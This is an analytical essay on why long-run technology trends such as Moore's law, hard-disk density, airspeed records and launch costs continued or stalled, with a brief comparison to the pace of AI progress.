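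On this evidence, the transistor count kept growing as Moore's law predicted, while most of the benefits that had come with it weakened at different times. Voltage and clock speed levelled off in the early to mid-2000s, the fall in cost slowed during the 2010s, and memory cells stopped shrinking around 2020. New drivers of growth did replace old ones, but after 2005 each new driver preserved fewer of the old benefits. A twenty-year extrapolation of the transistor count from 2004 would have been about right, but assuming that clock speed would keep pace would have overestimated it by a factor of several hundred.

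However, the late 1990s may be the wrong standard. Before the early 1990s, Rieger's combined figure improved about 2.9-fold every two years, close to the recent rate. Rieger suggests that the decade of near-perfect Dennard scaling was the anomaly. If so, the straight line of transistor counts did not show when a temporary boom in the value of each transistor began or ended.

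## Did Moore's law hold because the industry planned for it?

Chipmakers put new techniques into production at more even intervals than engineers had invented them, possibly because the industry shared a schedule. On the self-fulfilling account, Moore's law held because chipmakers and their suppliers expected it to hold and planned for it. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces the law's history in these terms. Moore accepted the description, saying that once such a pattern is established, "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in Bits&Chips, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, 2023).

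### How a forecast becomes a schedule

A new generation of chips needs new lithography tools, chemicals, wafers, measuring equipment and design software, and separate firms make most of these. A tool that is ready two years before its materials are earns nothing while it waits. If a generation depends on 20 suppliers, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready by a given date, all 20 will be ready only 12% of the time. If each supplier's chance rises to 99%, the figure is 82%. A shared date gives every supplier a target and lets planners find the parts most likely to be late while there is still time to work on them.

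Competition makes the date hard for chipmakers to ignore. Moore thought of them as selling real estate, at a price that had stayed near a billion dollars an acre throughout his career. A new generation fits about twice as many transistors on each acre, so a firm one generation behind pays about twice as much for each transistor. Its chips also perform worse, and Moore called the combination "competitively catastrophic".

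This pressure can keep firms moving faster than they would like. Each generation requires expensive research and new factories, and people in the industry repeatedly called for more time between generations to improve profits. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reported that nothing came of these calls, because no firm could safely slow down while its rivals might keep going.

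According to Moore, once chipmakers realised that a new generation was arriving every three years, they began moving to a new one every two years to get ahead of one another. Awareness of the trend therefore made it steeper, so the prediction was not strictly self-fulfilling.

### The roadmaps

Formal planning began as a response to Japanese competition. In 1987 the US government decided to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers with a budget of $200 million a year. About 20 planners from the future member companies set up workshops on some 30 subjects, from lithography to robotics, according to *International Technology Roadmaps*, an insiders' history (Spencer and Seidel, 2004).

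The first roadmap for the whole American industry followed in 1992. Moore chaired a three-day workshop in Texas, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government worked out what each generation of chips would need until 2007. They divided up the cost of processing a wafer, giving lithography 35% and cleaning 20%. They also concluded that too little was being invested in fields such as design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing. In response, SEMATECH's board started work in the neglected fields the next year.

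For the 1994 update, the planners assumed that Moore's law would continue for another 15 years, partly because there was no agreed alternative. Many experts doubted the assumption, but according to Spencer and Seidel they could not agree on how the pace would slow.

In 1998 industry groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the Americans to create the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. Competition authorities might normally object when rivals coordinate the launch of new technology, but a US law of the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited immunity. Flamm wrote that in no other global high-technology industry did all the major producers coordinate in such detail.

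The ITRS tables gave a target for each property of a chip in each year, and marked in red the targets that nobody knew how to meet, which engineers called "red bricks". In slides on the 2001 edition, Kahng (2002) alternatively defined a red brick as something that "REQUIRES billions of dollars in R&D investment". The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest compared the red entries in the 1999 edition to a brick wall in front of the 70-nanometre devices due in 2008. According to the ITRS summary, most red entries were no more than five years away by the next full edition.

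One red brick was the insulator under the transistor's gate. Semiconductor Digest reported that the roadmap's 2001 edition showed red entries for the insulator for 2005 onward, pending a high-κ material or some other solution. The roadmap gave suppliers and research managers a common deadline for making high-κ insulators work, although it did not originate the idea. Intel introduced its version in 2007.

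The ITRS ended in 2016. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, cited reports that Intel and others had withdrawn around 2012. In the final edition, the planners projected that transistor gates would stop getting shorter in 2021, according to SemiWiki. The engineering society IEEE announced a successor in May 2016, according to EP&T's *IEEE unveils next lifecycle phase of international roadmap* (2017). The new roadmap also covers whole systems, data centres and quantum computing, and IEEE published an update in 2025.

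### Twenty years without a roadmap

Moore's law was already steady before the industry had a formal roadmap, so the industry did not need one to produce a straight line. Flamm's 2020 history puts new generations about three years apart from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, and the number of components on a microprocessor had been doubling about every two years since the early 1970s.

The industry did have an informal plan. From the mid-1970s, each generation of memory chips held four times as many bits as the last and arrived about three years later, so a toolmaker could easily work out when the next one was due. This makes it difficult to test whether Moore's law was self-fulfilling between 1965 and 1992, because everyone could see the trend and might have been following it. A self-fulfilling prediction can't explain the years from 1959 to 1965, when yearly doubling had begun but Moore had not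 yet described the trend. Moore also recalled that the industry did not analyse its pace explicitly at first.

Wally Rhines, former head of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, has an explanation that requires no target at all. In many industries, costs follow a learning curve, falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

$$c = c_0\,Q^{-b}$$

Here $c$ is the cost per unit, $Q$ is the total made so far, $c_0$ is the cost of the first unit, and $b$ sets how fast costs fall with experience. If $Q$ grows by the same percentage every year, cost falls by a constant percentage every year, so both are straight lines on a log plot. For example, if each doubling of $Q$ cuts costs by 30%, costs fall by 30% a year when $Q$ doubles every year and by 16% a year when it doubles every two years.

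The learning curve links falling costs to growing output, but it doesn't explain why output grew so steadily. Part of the reason must be that cheaper transistors attract more buyers. But cumulative output can't keep doubling every year forever, and Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* states that cost reductions must slow as the accumulated volume becomes very large. The learning curve also doesn't explain why new generations arrived when they did.

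### From three years to two

The best test of planning's effect came in the 1990s, when the planned interval changed. In 1992 SEMATECH set a goal of cutting the time between generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still had three-year intervals, but the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year ahead of it. The planners adopted two-year intervals only afterwards, in the 1997 roadmap.

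So practice changed before the published roadmap did, but after SEMATECH had set its goal. Flamm attributes part of the acceleration to the coordinated effort and another part to stronger competition.

Intel left the memory business in 1985, and by 1991 it was adopting new generations three years later than the memory makers. That lag gave Intel its own reason to hurry, so it adopted a new generation every two years and caught up in 1997. But catching up doesn't explain why it then kept to roughly the same cycle until 2014.

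Chip prices also began falling faster at about the right time, but not only for the products most affected by the roadmap. The quality-adjusted price of memory chips (DRAM) fell by 8% a year in 1991–95 and by 53% a year in 1995–99. The price of power transistors, which gain much less from finer lithography, fell by 1% a year in the first period and 10% a year in the second. Something besides the quicker arrival of new chip generations must also have pushed prices down.

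The number of transistors per chip doubled about every two years both before and after the new schedule, because chipmakers had previously offset the slower shrinking with larger chips. The 1990s roadmaps may help explain why density accelerated, but they don't explain well why Moore's law stayed straight over the whole period.

Planning more plausibly explains the regular launches that followed. Intel shipped its first products of successive generations in 2002, 2004, 2006, 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2014. If launches had come at random, on average once every two years, the chance of six two-year gaps in a row would be less than 1 in 300. Intel also reported that the silicon area per transistor fell by the same 38% in each of the five generations up to 2012. Flamm found this constancy puzzling and suspected that Intel had estimated the figures from a long-run trend instead of measuring them.

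### Targets the industry missed

The industry met some of the targets its planners set in 1992 much better than others. If a target were enough to produce progress, the industry would have met them all about equally well.

| Measure | Target set in 1992 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 250-nanometre features | 1998 | 1997 at Intel |
| 100-nanometre features | 2007 | Intel reached its 90-nanometre generation in 2004 |
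| Area of a logic chip | 1,250 mm² by 2007 | lithography tools still print at most about 850 mm² at once |
| Wafer diameter | up to 400 mm from 1998 | 300 mm from about 2002, nothing larger since |
| Cost of processing a given area of wafer | 5% lower in 2007 than in 2001 | 24% higher at Intel in 2006 than in 2002 |

Transistors shrank up to three years ahead of schedule, while chip area and costs missed their targets. The finer features partly made up for those misses, because chipmakers could fit as many transistors on a smaller chip and tolerate more expensive wafers. An aggregate trend can stay straight even when parts of the plan fail, if engineers are free to move effort towards whatever is working.

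The planners' record was worst for clock speed. In the 2001 roadmap, they projected that it would double about every three years until 2010, an eightfold increase, but it stalled in 2003–04. The industry had a target, strong competition and plenty of money, but it could not make a transistor that ran eight times as fast without overheating.

A target works only where a solution exists. But if every target the industry meets is credited to planning and every miss is attributed to physics, the self-fulfilling account risks becoming impossible to refute. To avoid this, someone would have to say in advance which targets have solutions, and the planners were not good at it. In 2001 they expected clock speeds to go on rising, but the rise stopped within three years. They also knew of no satisfactory replacement for the gate insulator, which engineers replaced within six years.

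The planners could not always identify the winning technique either. At the early SEMATECH workshops, they considered options including X-rays for printing 350-nanometre features, but did not foresee stretching i-line, an existing ultraviolet technique, that far. The industry chose i-line only in 1994, in time for production. The shared date was still useful, because engineers knew what any technique would have to do and by when.

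### Intel's missed generation

Intel made its two-year cycle a public commitment and from 2007 called it "tick-tock", with a new manufacturing process one year and a new processor design the next. The 14-nanometre process reached customers in 2014, but the next one, at 10 nanometres, took nearly five years. Intel acknowledged the end of tick-tock in its 2016 annual report. It had fallen behind schedule despite its public commitment, pressure from rivals and a long record of success.

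The roadmap's end did not cause Intel's delay, since the company's last process on the two-year cycle, at 14 nanometres, came out two years before the ITRS closed. The physics of silicon does not fully explain the delay either, because TSMC was making what it called 10-nanometre chips for Apple by early 2017, although many in the industry considered them only half a generation ahead of Intel's 14-nanometre process. TSMC and others continued to introduce new generations, so the aggregate trend no longer depended on Intel.

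Customers had already shown that they would skip a new generation if it wasn't worth the cost. Nvidia and AMD, direct rivals in graphics chips, both launched 28-nanometre products in 2011, skipped the 20-nanometre generation because of its disappointing costs, and moved to 14 and 16 nanometres only in 2016. A firm that falls behind suffers Moore's "catastrophic" disadvantage only if the new process makes transistors cheaper or better by enough to cover its cost. As that benefit shrinks, competition puts less pressure on firms to keep to the schedule.

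Planning probably made new chip generations arrive more regularly, and some of them earlier. It worked by coordinating techniques that were already within reach, and it did not keep individual measures on course when no affordable technique was available.

### AI without a shared roadmap

AI has nothing as formal as the ITRS. The foundries that make AI chips announce dates for their next processes years ahead, such as 2028 for TSMC's A14, and chip designers can plan around them. But these dates are individual companies' plans for one input to AI, not targets shared by every developer and supplier for what an AI system should be able to do in a given year.

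METR published the time-horizon measure in 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019, so developers could not have been aiming at that line during its first six years. Moore's first five points raise the same problem for the claim that the chip trend was self-fulfilling. Developers may have kept AI progress steady indirectly, by planning regular increases in computing power, but that would be weaker evidence of a self-fulfilling trend than a shared target for the measure itself.

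AI developers have been able to see the trend since 2025, and they compete at least as fiercely as chipmakers did. That could keep them investing when progress becomes harder. But the doubling time might still change. When chipmakers recognised their three-year cycle, they tried to beat it.

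## Which trends stalled although a successor was available?

The hard-disk trend slowed around 2010, even though manufacturers competed fiercely, drew up roadmaps and knew which technology they wanted next. That technology took another fifteen years to reach customers in quantity. Progress in aircraft speed and the cost of reaching orbit also stalled, although engineers had already built faster aircraft and reusable spacecraft.

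### Kryder's law

A hard disk stores each bit as a tiny magnetised patch on a spinning platter. Its areal density is the number of bits per square inch. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, published in 2005, named the rapid growth of this number after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Density had risen 1,000-fold in less than 15 years, which is a doubling about every 18 months. (Faster versions of the law also circulated, such as the 13-month doubling that Sood and colleagues tested.)

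The growth had not always been so fast. The first three rates below come from the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*, and the last from Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*.

| Period | Growth in density per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 1971 to about 1991 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1990s and early 2000s | 60% | 1.5 years |
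| 2012–2025 | 8.5% | 8.5 years |

Disks had already gone through one slowdown, which lasted twenty years and ended when manufacturers adopted thin-film disks and magnetoresistive heads. Older heads read each bit from the current it induced in a coil. A magnetoresistive head contains a material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, so it can read much smaller bits.

The second slowdown was deeper. In 2025 the densest disk on sale held about 2,130 gigabits per square inch. If density had kept growing after 2012 at 40% a year, its average over the preceding decades, that disk would have held about 27 times as much. Estimates of the slower rate vary, but all are far below 40%. Lauhoff and Shahidi also give about 11% a year, and *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, an earlier IBM analysis by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, found 14% a year over eight years.

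In *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), Kryder and Chang Soo Kim extrapolated the old trend to 2020. They expected a small two-disk drive to hold more than 14 terabytes and cost about $40, or less than $3 a terabyte. In 2025 disks still cost about $15 a terabyte on average. They also expected flash memory, which stores data on chips, to reach its technical limits before 2020. Instead, manufacturers began stacking flash cells vertically, and flash density grew by 31% a year from 2012 to 2025. Flash still costs more than four times as much per terabyte as disk, so it has not replaced disks for bulk storage.

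Disk makers found other ways to keep costs falling. The cost per bit is the cost per unit of disk area divided by the density. Lauhoff and Shahidi found that disk cost per bit fell by 13% a year, but the growth in density accounts for only about 8%, so the cost per area must have fallen by nearly 6% a year. One reason is that manufacturers filled drives with helium instead of air, which let them fit more disks into the same case. This is input substitution, and the number of disks that can fit in a case limits how far it can go.

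### Heat-assisted recording

Disk makers have to write a bit, read it clearly and preserve it for years. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) calls the conflict between these requirements a "trilemma". Each bit covers several magnetic grains, and a smaller bit needs smaller grains to give a clean signal. But random heat can flip a small grain. A standard formula gives the average time before this happens:

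$$\tau = \tau_0\, e^{KV/k_B T}$$

Here $\tau_0$ is about a billionth of a second, $V$ is the grain's volume, $K$ measures how strongly its material resists flipping, and $k_B T$ is the typical heat energy at temperature $T$. If the exponent is 60, a grain keeps its direction for billions of years. Halving the volume reduces the exponent to 30, and the grain then keeps its direction for only about three hours. A material with twice the $K$ would bring the exponent back to 60, but the head would then need about twice the magnetic field to write a bit, and existing materials limit the field a head can produce.

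Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) gets around the conflict by using a laser to briefly heat the spot so that the head can write to it. The spot then cools and becomes stable again, typically in under a nanosecond. According to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*, engineers at RCA filed a patent on the principle in 1954, and Seagate began work on it in the late 1990s.

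*After A Decade, HAMR Is Still Nearly Here* (Rosenthal, 2020) describes a 2009 Seagate roadmap in which HAMR would take over in 2010 and be replaced by another technology around 2015. Seagate showed a prototype in 2012 and by 2019 was supplying a few drives to selected customers. Its rival Western Digital had abandoned HAMR by 2017 in favour of a microwave method. Western Digital planned to sell the first microwave drives in 2019, but in 2020 it was shipping drives with a simpler modification of its existing heads. Seagate began shipping HAMR drives in quantity in early 2025 (Rosenthal, 2026, *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*).

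The main obstacle was that HAMR did not yet work well enough to sell. In 2014 two essential parts still needed development: a device that concentrates light onto a spot far smaller than its wavelength, and a suitable magnetic coating for the disk. The parts also had to be affordable and last for years. Western Digital's *The HAMR Future* explains that a drive needs glass for all 11 of its disks, and a laser and optical parts for each of its 22 heads.

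Disk makers may also have lacked money for research. Growing sales helped chipmakers pay for harder research, but Seagate's revenue was $14.9 billion in 2012 and $12.2 billion in fiscal 2026, before adjusting for inflation (Mellor 2026, *Seagate HAMRing customers*). Weak demand for storage is a less likely cause, since the total capacity of disks shipped grew by 12% a year from 2012 to 2025. The 2011 floods in Thailand, which disrupted disk production, cannot explain the slowdown because it began in 2010.

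### The airspeed record

Aircraft speed is a good example of succession followed by a stall. The table lists some of the official speed records for aircraft that take off under their own power.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin racer | piston and propeller | 204 km/h | – |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston and propeller | 755 km/h | 5.2% |
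| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | turbojet | 976 km/h | 4.4% |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | turbojet with bypass | 3,332 km/h | 6.3% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | turbojet with bypass | 3,530 km/h | 0.5% |

The air speed record grew at a fairly steady rate for half a century, even though engineers changed the type of engine. Propellers lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound, and jets arrived soon after propeller aircraft neared that limit. But the record has risen by only 6% since 1965 and not at all since 1976.

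*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on forecasting, attributes the final record to ramjets and puts their limit at about 3,500 km/h. A ramjet has no compressor and compresses air by its forward speed. The SR-71's engines were turbojets that sent part of the air around the core at high speed, so they worked only partly like ramjets. Ramjets had also already flown faster than 3,500 km/h, since an uncrewed test vehicle, the Lockheed X-7, had exceeded four times the speed of sound by 1960. In 1967 the rocket-powered X-15 carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h, although a bomber had to lift it into the air first.

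Physics made higher speeds expensive. Air that piles up against the front of an aircraft heats up roughly with the square of the speed. At the SR-71's record speed it reaches a little over 400°C, and at twice that speed more than 1,600°C. There was also little reason to pay for a faster aircraft once satellites could do much of the SR-71's reconnaissance work. The essay also puts the stall down to a lack of economic and regulatory will, and this seems right. (Growth of 5% a year since 1976 would have brought the record to about 40,000 km/h, enough to leave Earth altogether.)

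The top speed of airliners actually fell. Concorde entered service in 1976 at twice the speed of sound, and only 14 ever flew for airlines. The technology worked, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large subsonic jet, and too few passengers would pay what it cost. The United States had also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which ruled out many routes that could have filled more aircraft. Air France and British Airways retired Concorde in 2003, three years after a fatal crash, and had no supersonic replacement.

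### Reusable rockets

Launch costs fell steeply in the first decade of spaceflight and then stalled. Between 1970 and 2000, putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit cost roughly $18,500 on average, with no lasting decline. Reusing rockets was the obvious way to cut the cost, and NASA's partly reusable Space Shuttle first flew in 1981. But a Shuttle launch cost about $1.5 billion and carried up to 27,500 kilograms, so each kilogram cost nearly $55,000, about three times the average.

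NASA had planned for around 50 Shuttle flights a year, but the Shuttle needed so much work between flights that it made 135 in 30 years, or 4.5 a year. A programme with fixed costs of $3 billion a year would pay $60 million per flight at the planned rate but about $670 million at the actual one. Reuse saves money only if the vehicle flies often, which requires both quick repairs and enough customers.

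The trend resumed with SpaceX's Falcon 9, which had a list price of $62 million in 2018 for up to 22,800 kilograms, or about $2,700 per kilogram. The rocket was already cheap before SpaceX first reused a booster in 2017, so reuse cannot fully explain the low price. SpaceX also created much of its own demand by launching its Starlink communications satellites, and its Falcon rockets flew more than 130 times in 2024.

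### When users are not ready for the successor

A better successor can take a decade to displace the old technology, even when it is already on sale. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) measured how long new generations of lithography tools took after their first sale to outsell the old ones. Every new generation between 1972 and 2009 could print finer lines than the one it competed with.

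In their explanation, two things determine this delay. The first is whether the masks, which carry the circuit pattern, and the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, are ready for the new tool. If they aren't, its finer resolution is of little use. The second is whether the old tool keeps improving after the new one appears.

| Masks and resists for the new tool | Old tool | New generations | Time to overtake |
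|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ready | Near its limit | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
| Mostly ready | Still improving | I-line | 7 years |
| Not ready | Still improving | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | More than 11 years on average; 157 nm never did |
| Not ready | Near its limit | Electron beam, X-ray | Never |

The 248-nanometre tools, first sold in 1988, took 11 years to overtake I-line because they needed a new kind of resist. Conference papers on the resist problem peaked in 1994, and sales rose sharply as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile, a new type of mask improved I-line's resolution from 500 to 350 nanometres, which raised the standard the 248-nanometre tools had to beat.

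Adner and Kapoor sorted all ten cases correctly by speed, but the test is weaker than it looks because they judged how far an old tool could improve by how much it did improve after the new one appeared. If customers abandon a tool quickly, manufacturers have little reason to improve it, so a short delay could cause low improvement rather than result from it. They acknowledged that they had measured only actual improvement, though the experts they interviewed agreed on where the technical limits lay. Adner and Kapoor also expected electron-beam and X-ray tools to take over rapidly once their masks and resists were ready, but g-line, which could use existing masks and resists, replaced the old projection tools first.

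Chipmakers kept to Moore's law through these delays by deliberately extending the old tools. In the 1991 roadmap, planners expected 193-nanometre tools to take over in 1996, when 248-nanometre tools would reach their limit at 250-nanometre features. When the resist for the 193-nanometre tools ran late, the industry moved research money back to the 248-nanometre tools, which printed 130-nanometre features by 2001. Research on lens materials for 157-nanometre tools, which never caught on, also improved the lenses of the 193-nanometre tools they were meant to replace.

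The planners were usually too optimistic about the new generations. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kapoor said that industry roadmaps put new technologies three to five years from mainstream use, but that the technologies more often took twice as long or never reached it.

### How long the old technology can fill the gap

A late successor does not have to bend the line if everything else improves the aggregate by enough in the meantime. For chips, a five-year delay at a two-year doubling time requires a factor of 5.7. Shrinking features from 250 to 130 nanometres fits about 3.7 times as many into the same area, so larger chips and better design had to supply only a factor of about 1.5. For disks, keeping up growth of 40% a year from 2012 to 2025 would have required a factor of 79, and density rose by a factor of 2.9. Disk makers had a late successor and an old technology near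 its limit, the combination that Adner and Kapoor warned could lead to stagnation. (HAMR's problems differed in one respect: they lay inside the drive and delayed its first sale, while Adner and Kapoor's clock starts at the first sale.)

Having several candidate successors improves the odds, as it did for G-line when the masks and resists for X-ray and electron-beam tools weren't ready. But the number of candidates is a poor guide to whether one will succeed. Kryder and Kim examined 13 possible replacements for disks and flash in 2009, and thought two of them might compete on cost by 2020. In 2026 Lauhoff and Shahidi still saw no viable alternative to disk, flash and tape for the next ten years. Kryder also said in 2009 that companies tended to invest where they had the most know-how, which wasn't always where the technical potential was greatest.

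For a trend to continue, someone also has to want more of what is being measured. Chipmakers kept buying finer lithography because finer features made chips cheaper and better. Airlines could make more money with fuller, more efficient aircraft than with faster ones, and the armed forces could get pictures from orbit instead of from faster aircraft. In such cases the measured trend stalls while progress continues on another measure. Optical discs may be another example. Fontana and colleagues found that the density of Blu-ray discs had hardly grown, and Lauhoff and Shahidi report that few archives adopted optical storage and that one archival format ended in 2023.

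A forecaster could have checked most of this in advance. In 2005 Kryder already knew that shrinking bits were becoming unstable and that HAMR was a possible remedy. The timing was harder to predict, because a laboratory demonstration gives little indication of when a successor will be reliable and cheap. Disks lost more than a decade of growth to that delay.

Growth in disk density may now be speeding up again. Seagate is shipping HAMR drives of up to 44 terabytes in volume to two large cloud companies, and an industry research council cited by Western Digital projects that density growth can return to about 20% a year. Seagate's plans look slower. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) showed a roadmap from drives of up to 36 terabytes in 2024 to more than 80 terabytes by 2033 at the latest. Reaching 80 terabytes in 2033 would require growth of about 9% a year, or about 14%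 if Seagate gets there in 2030. The schedule has already slipped. Seagate had planned 50-terabyte drives for 2026 but now expects to start testing them with customers in 2027, according to *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026). Even an immediate return to 40% a year would leave density about 27 times below its old trend line.

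## Do trends look straight because of which ones we pick?

In 2005, Moore's law and Kryder's law both looked like good examples of steady progress, but a few years later only Moore's law did. People mostly remember the trends that kept going, so a list of famous straight lines is a poor guide to how often a new driver arrives in time to sustain a trend. This survivorship bias is one of four ways a trend can look straight without a steady process behind it. The other three are rewording a law when it starts to fail, choosing the measure or period after seeing the data, and relying on a log plot, where large errors look small. A trend can also really be straight, but only by coincidence, in which case there is no reason to expect it to continue.

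### What a long record is worth

Suppose 100 trends start out straight, and each needs a new driver every decade to stay that way. If each has a 50% chance of getting one in time each decade, about 3 are still straight after fifty years. Those three would probably be famous for their long records, but each would still have a 50% chance of breaking in the next decade.

But some trends may be more durable than others, because their technologies have more room to improve or their industries have more money. Give each trend its own chance $p$ of surviving a decade, with these chances spread evenly from 0 to 1. The share that survives $n$ decades is then

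$$\int_0^1 p^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

and the chance that a survivor of $n$ decades lasts one more is

$$\frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Statisticians call this Laplace's rule of succession. After five decades it gives 6/7, or 86%, because most of the fragile trends have already broken.

| Decades survived | Trends left, equal durability | Chance of another decade | Trends left, mixed durability | Chance of another decade |
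|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 25 | 50% | 33 | 75% |
| 3 | 13 | 50% | 25 | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 17 | 86% |

We could tell the two cases apart if we knew how many trends had started, since 17 survivors is very different from 3, but not if we had heard only of the famous ones.

We can roughly estimate the effect of that ignorance. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two cases equally likely, picks one trend in advance, and watches it survive for five decades. Its survival favours mixed durability by more than 5 to 1, and the chance that it lasts a sixth decade is about 80%. Now suppose the forecaster hears about the trend only because it survived. Either set of 100 trends would almost certainly have contained at least one survivor, so its existence is hardly evidence for either case, and the chance falls to about 68%. Selection weakens the inference but still leaves the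 chance well above 50%.

The even spread of chances is a guess. The calculation also assumes that a trend's chance of breaking never changes, so it understates the risk for a trend that is running into a physical limit.

Real lists of trends that include the failures are hard to find. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, which they chose mainly because cost data were available. They then dropped 13 that had not improved significantly, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. This made sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Choosing technologies by available data also tends to leave out failures, because people seldom compile decades of prices for a product that failed early.

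### Several laws under one name

In a 2006 history of Moore's law, Mollick argued that the law seems accurate partly because it is really a series of different laws, which changed when the chip industry changed.

| When | Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year |
| 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | About 2 years, by 1980 |
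| Early 1980s | Density of memory chips | About 26 months |
| 1990s | Transistors on a processor, its speed, or the computing power a given sum buys | Usually quoted as 18 months |

Moore's 1965 argument was about cost, because integrated circuits still had to compete with separate components wired together by hand. By 1975 the industry was selling memory chips and microprocessors that were impractical to build that way, and Moore attributed the trend to technical improvements instead. He also forecast the slower doubling before the old rate had visibly failed, so the revision looked like foresight, though it came partly from knowing what Intel was developing. Mollick doesn't accuse Moore of protecting the law, and Moore recalled that hardly anyone was paying attention to it in 1975.

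The chart behind the 1975 forecast has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that few products of those years came close to the limit of what was possible. Leaving them out is defensible if the chart shows what factories could have made. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in *Science* with a label that no longer mentioned complex chips. Readers could easily take it for a record of almost twenty years of uninterrupted growth in chips generally. Mollick could not find exact counts for the missing chips but concluded that they would have fallen below the line.

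The popular figure of 18 months apparently came from an Intel colleague of Moore's, who combined the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds. Moore himself said "I never said 18 months" in an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, found that the industry's 2001 roadmap defined the law as doubling every 18 months but based its near-term processor forecasts on doubling every three years. Over a decade, an 18-month doubling time produces a hundredfold increase, compared with tenfold for a three-year one.

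Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the future of Moore's law*, hesitated to review the law's origins for fear of restricting its very loose definition. A law that covers whatever looks straight on a log plot can't be proved wrong, because a measure that bends stops counting as an example of it. Sood and colleagues similarly complained that a law with no fixed slope is open to hindsight bias.

People have kept proposing new versions of Moore's law. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) suggested restating it as a learning curve, because the old law was in danger of losing its meaning. ASML, which makes lithography tools, expects improvements to whole systems to play a much greater role than before. These versions may describe the industry better, but each needs its own evidence, because fifty years of transistor counts don't measure how whole systems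 have improved.

### Tuomi against Kurzweil

Tuomi went further than Mollick and argued that chips had never followed Moore's law. The main evidence was the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and only every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Then it jumped, largely because Intel moved memory from separate chips onto the processor. This took the Celeron, a budget processor, from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months in 1998.

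Tuomi's data refute the 18-month version of Moore's law, which people usually quoted, but fit Moore's own two-year version fairly well, at least over the whole period. Starting from 2,250 transistors in 1971, doubling every 18 months would give about 1.5 billion in 2000, when the Pentium 4 had 42 million. Doubling every two years would give 52 million, so the Pentium 4 was only about 20% short.

Tuomi also made choices. The data include cheap and mobile versions of each processor, whereas Moore's 1975 claim was about the most complex chips. A series with only each year's largest processor would probably have been smoother. Tuomi also divided the record into three periods whose slopes visibly differ.

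Tuomi's other main evidence was the price of computing, adjusted for quality, and here there is a mistake in the arithmetic. For desktop computers, Tuomi cited price falls of 18% a year in 1976–89, 34% in 1989–94 and 41% in 1994–99, and converted them into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months. Those are the doubling times of something that *grows* by 18%, 34% or 41% a year. For a falling price, the formula is

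$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1 - d)},$$

where $d$ is the yearly fall as a fraction, and the halving times are about 42, 20 and 16 months. So on these figures, prices in the late 1990s fell slightly faster than the 18-month rule requires, not slower. Tuomi also cited an estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes of only 17% a year for 1995–2000, which gives 45 months. Estimates differ this much because economists disagree about how to value a better computer. Tuomi's broader point survives the correction, since no single halving time fits the whole period.

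Kurzweil's answer relies on a different measure, the computing speed that $1,000 buys, and on the chart of 49 machines. If Moore's law is only the latest of five paradigms, a slow decade in one company's transistor counts matters little. Kurzweil also never claimed that the doubling time was constant.

Kurzweil and Tuomi largely defended claims that can both be true. Computing became enormously cheaper through several changes of technology, as Kurzweil held, and its rate of improvement varied a lot from one decade to the next, as Tuomi held. Tuomi's claim matters more to anyone extrapolating a doubling time over five or ten years. Kurzweil's data can't settle how much the rate varied between decades, because they cover only 49 machines over a century, about five per decade, and he chose which ones to include.

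Tuomi also expected Moore's law to become an increasingly misleading guide, but transistor counts were still doubling about every two years in 2024.

### Moving the points

A chip stays in production for years, so whoever draws the chart has to choose which date to plot it at. Tuomi's example is the 16-kilobit memory chip, which customers could buy in 1976 but factories didn't ship in large volumes until closer to 1983. With a doubling time of two years, that seven-year difference amounts to a factor of 11. If the lag between the two dates is the same for every chip, using one date throughout instead of the other shifts the whole line sideways without changing its slope. Mixing the two gives the author a lot of room to straighten the line, and most published charts of Moore's law don't specify which date they use.

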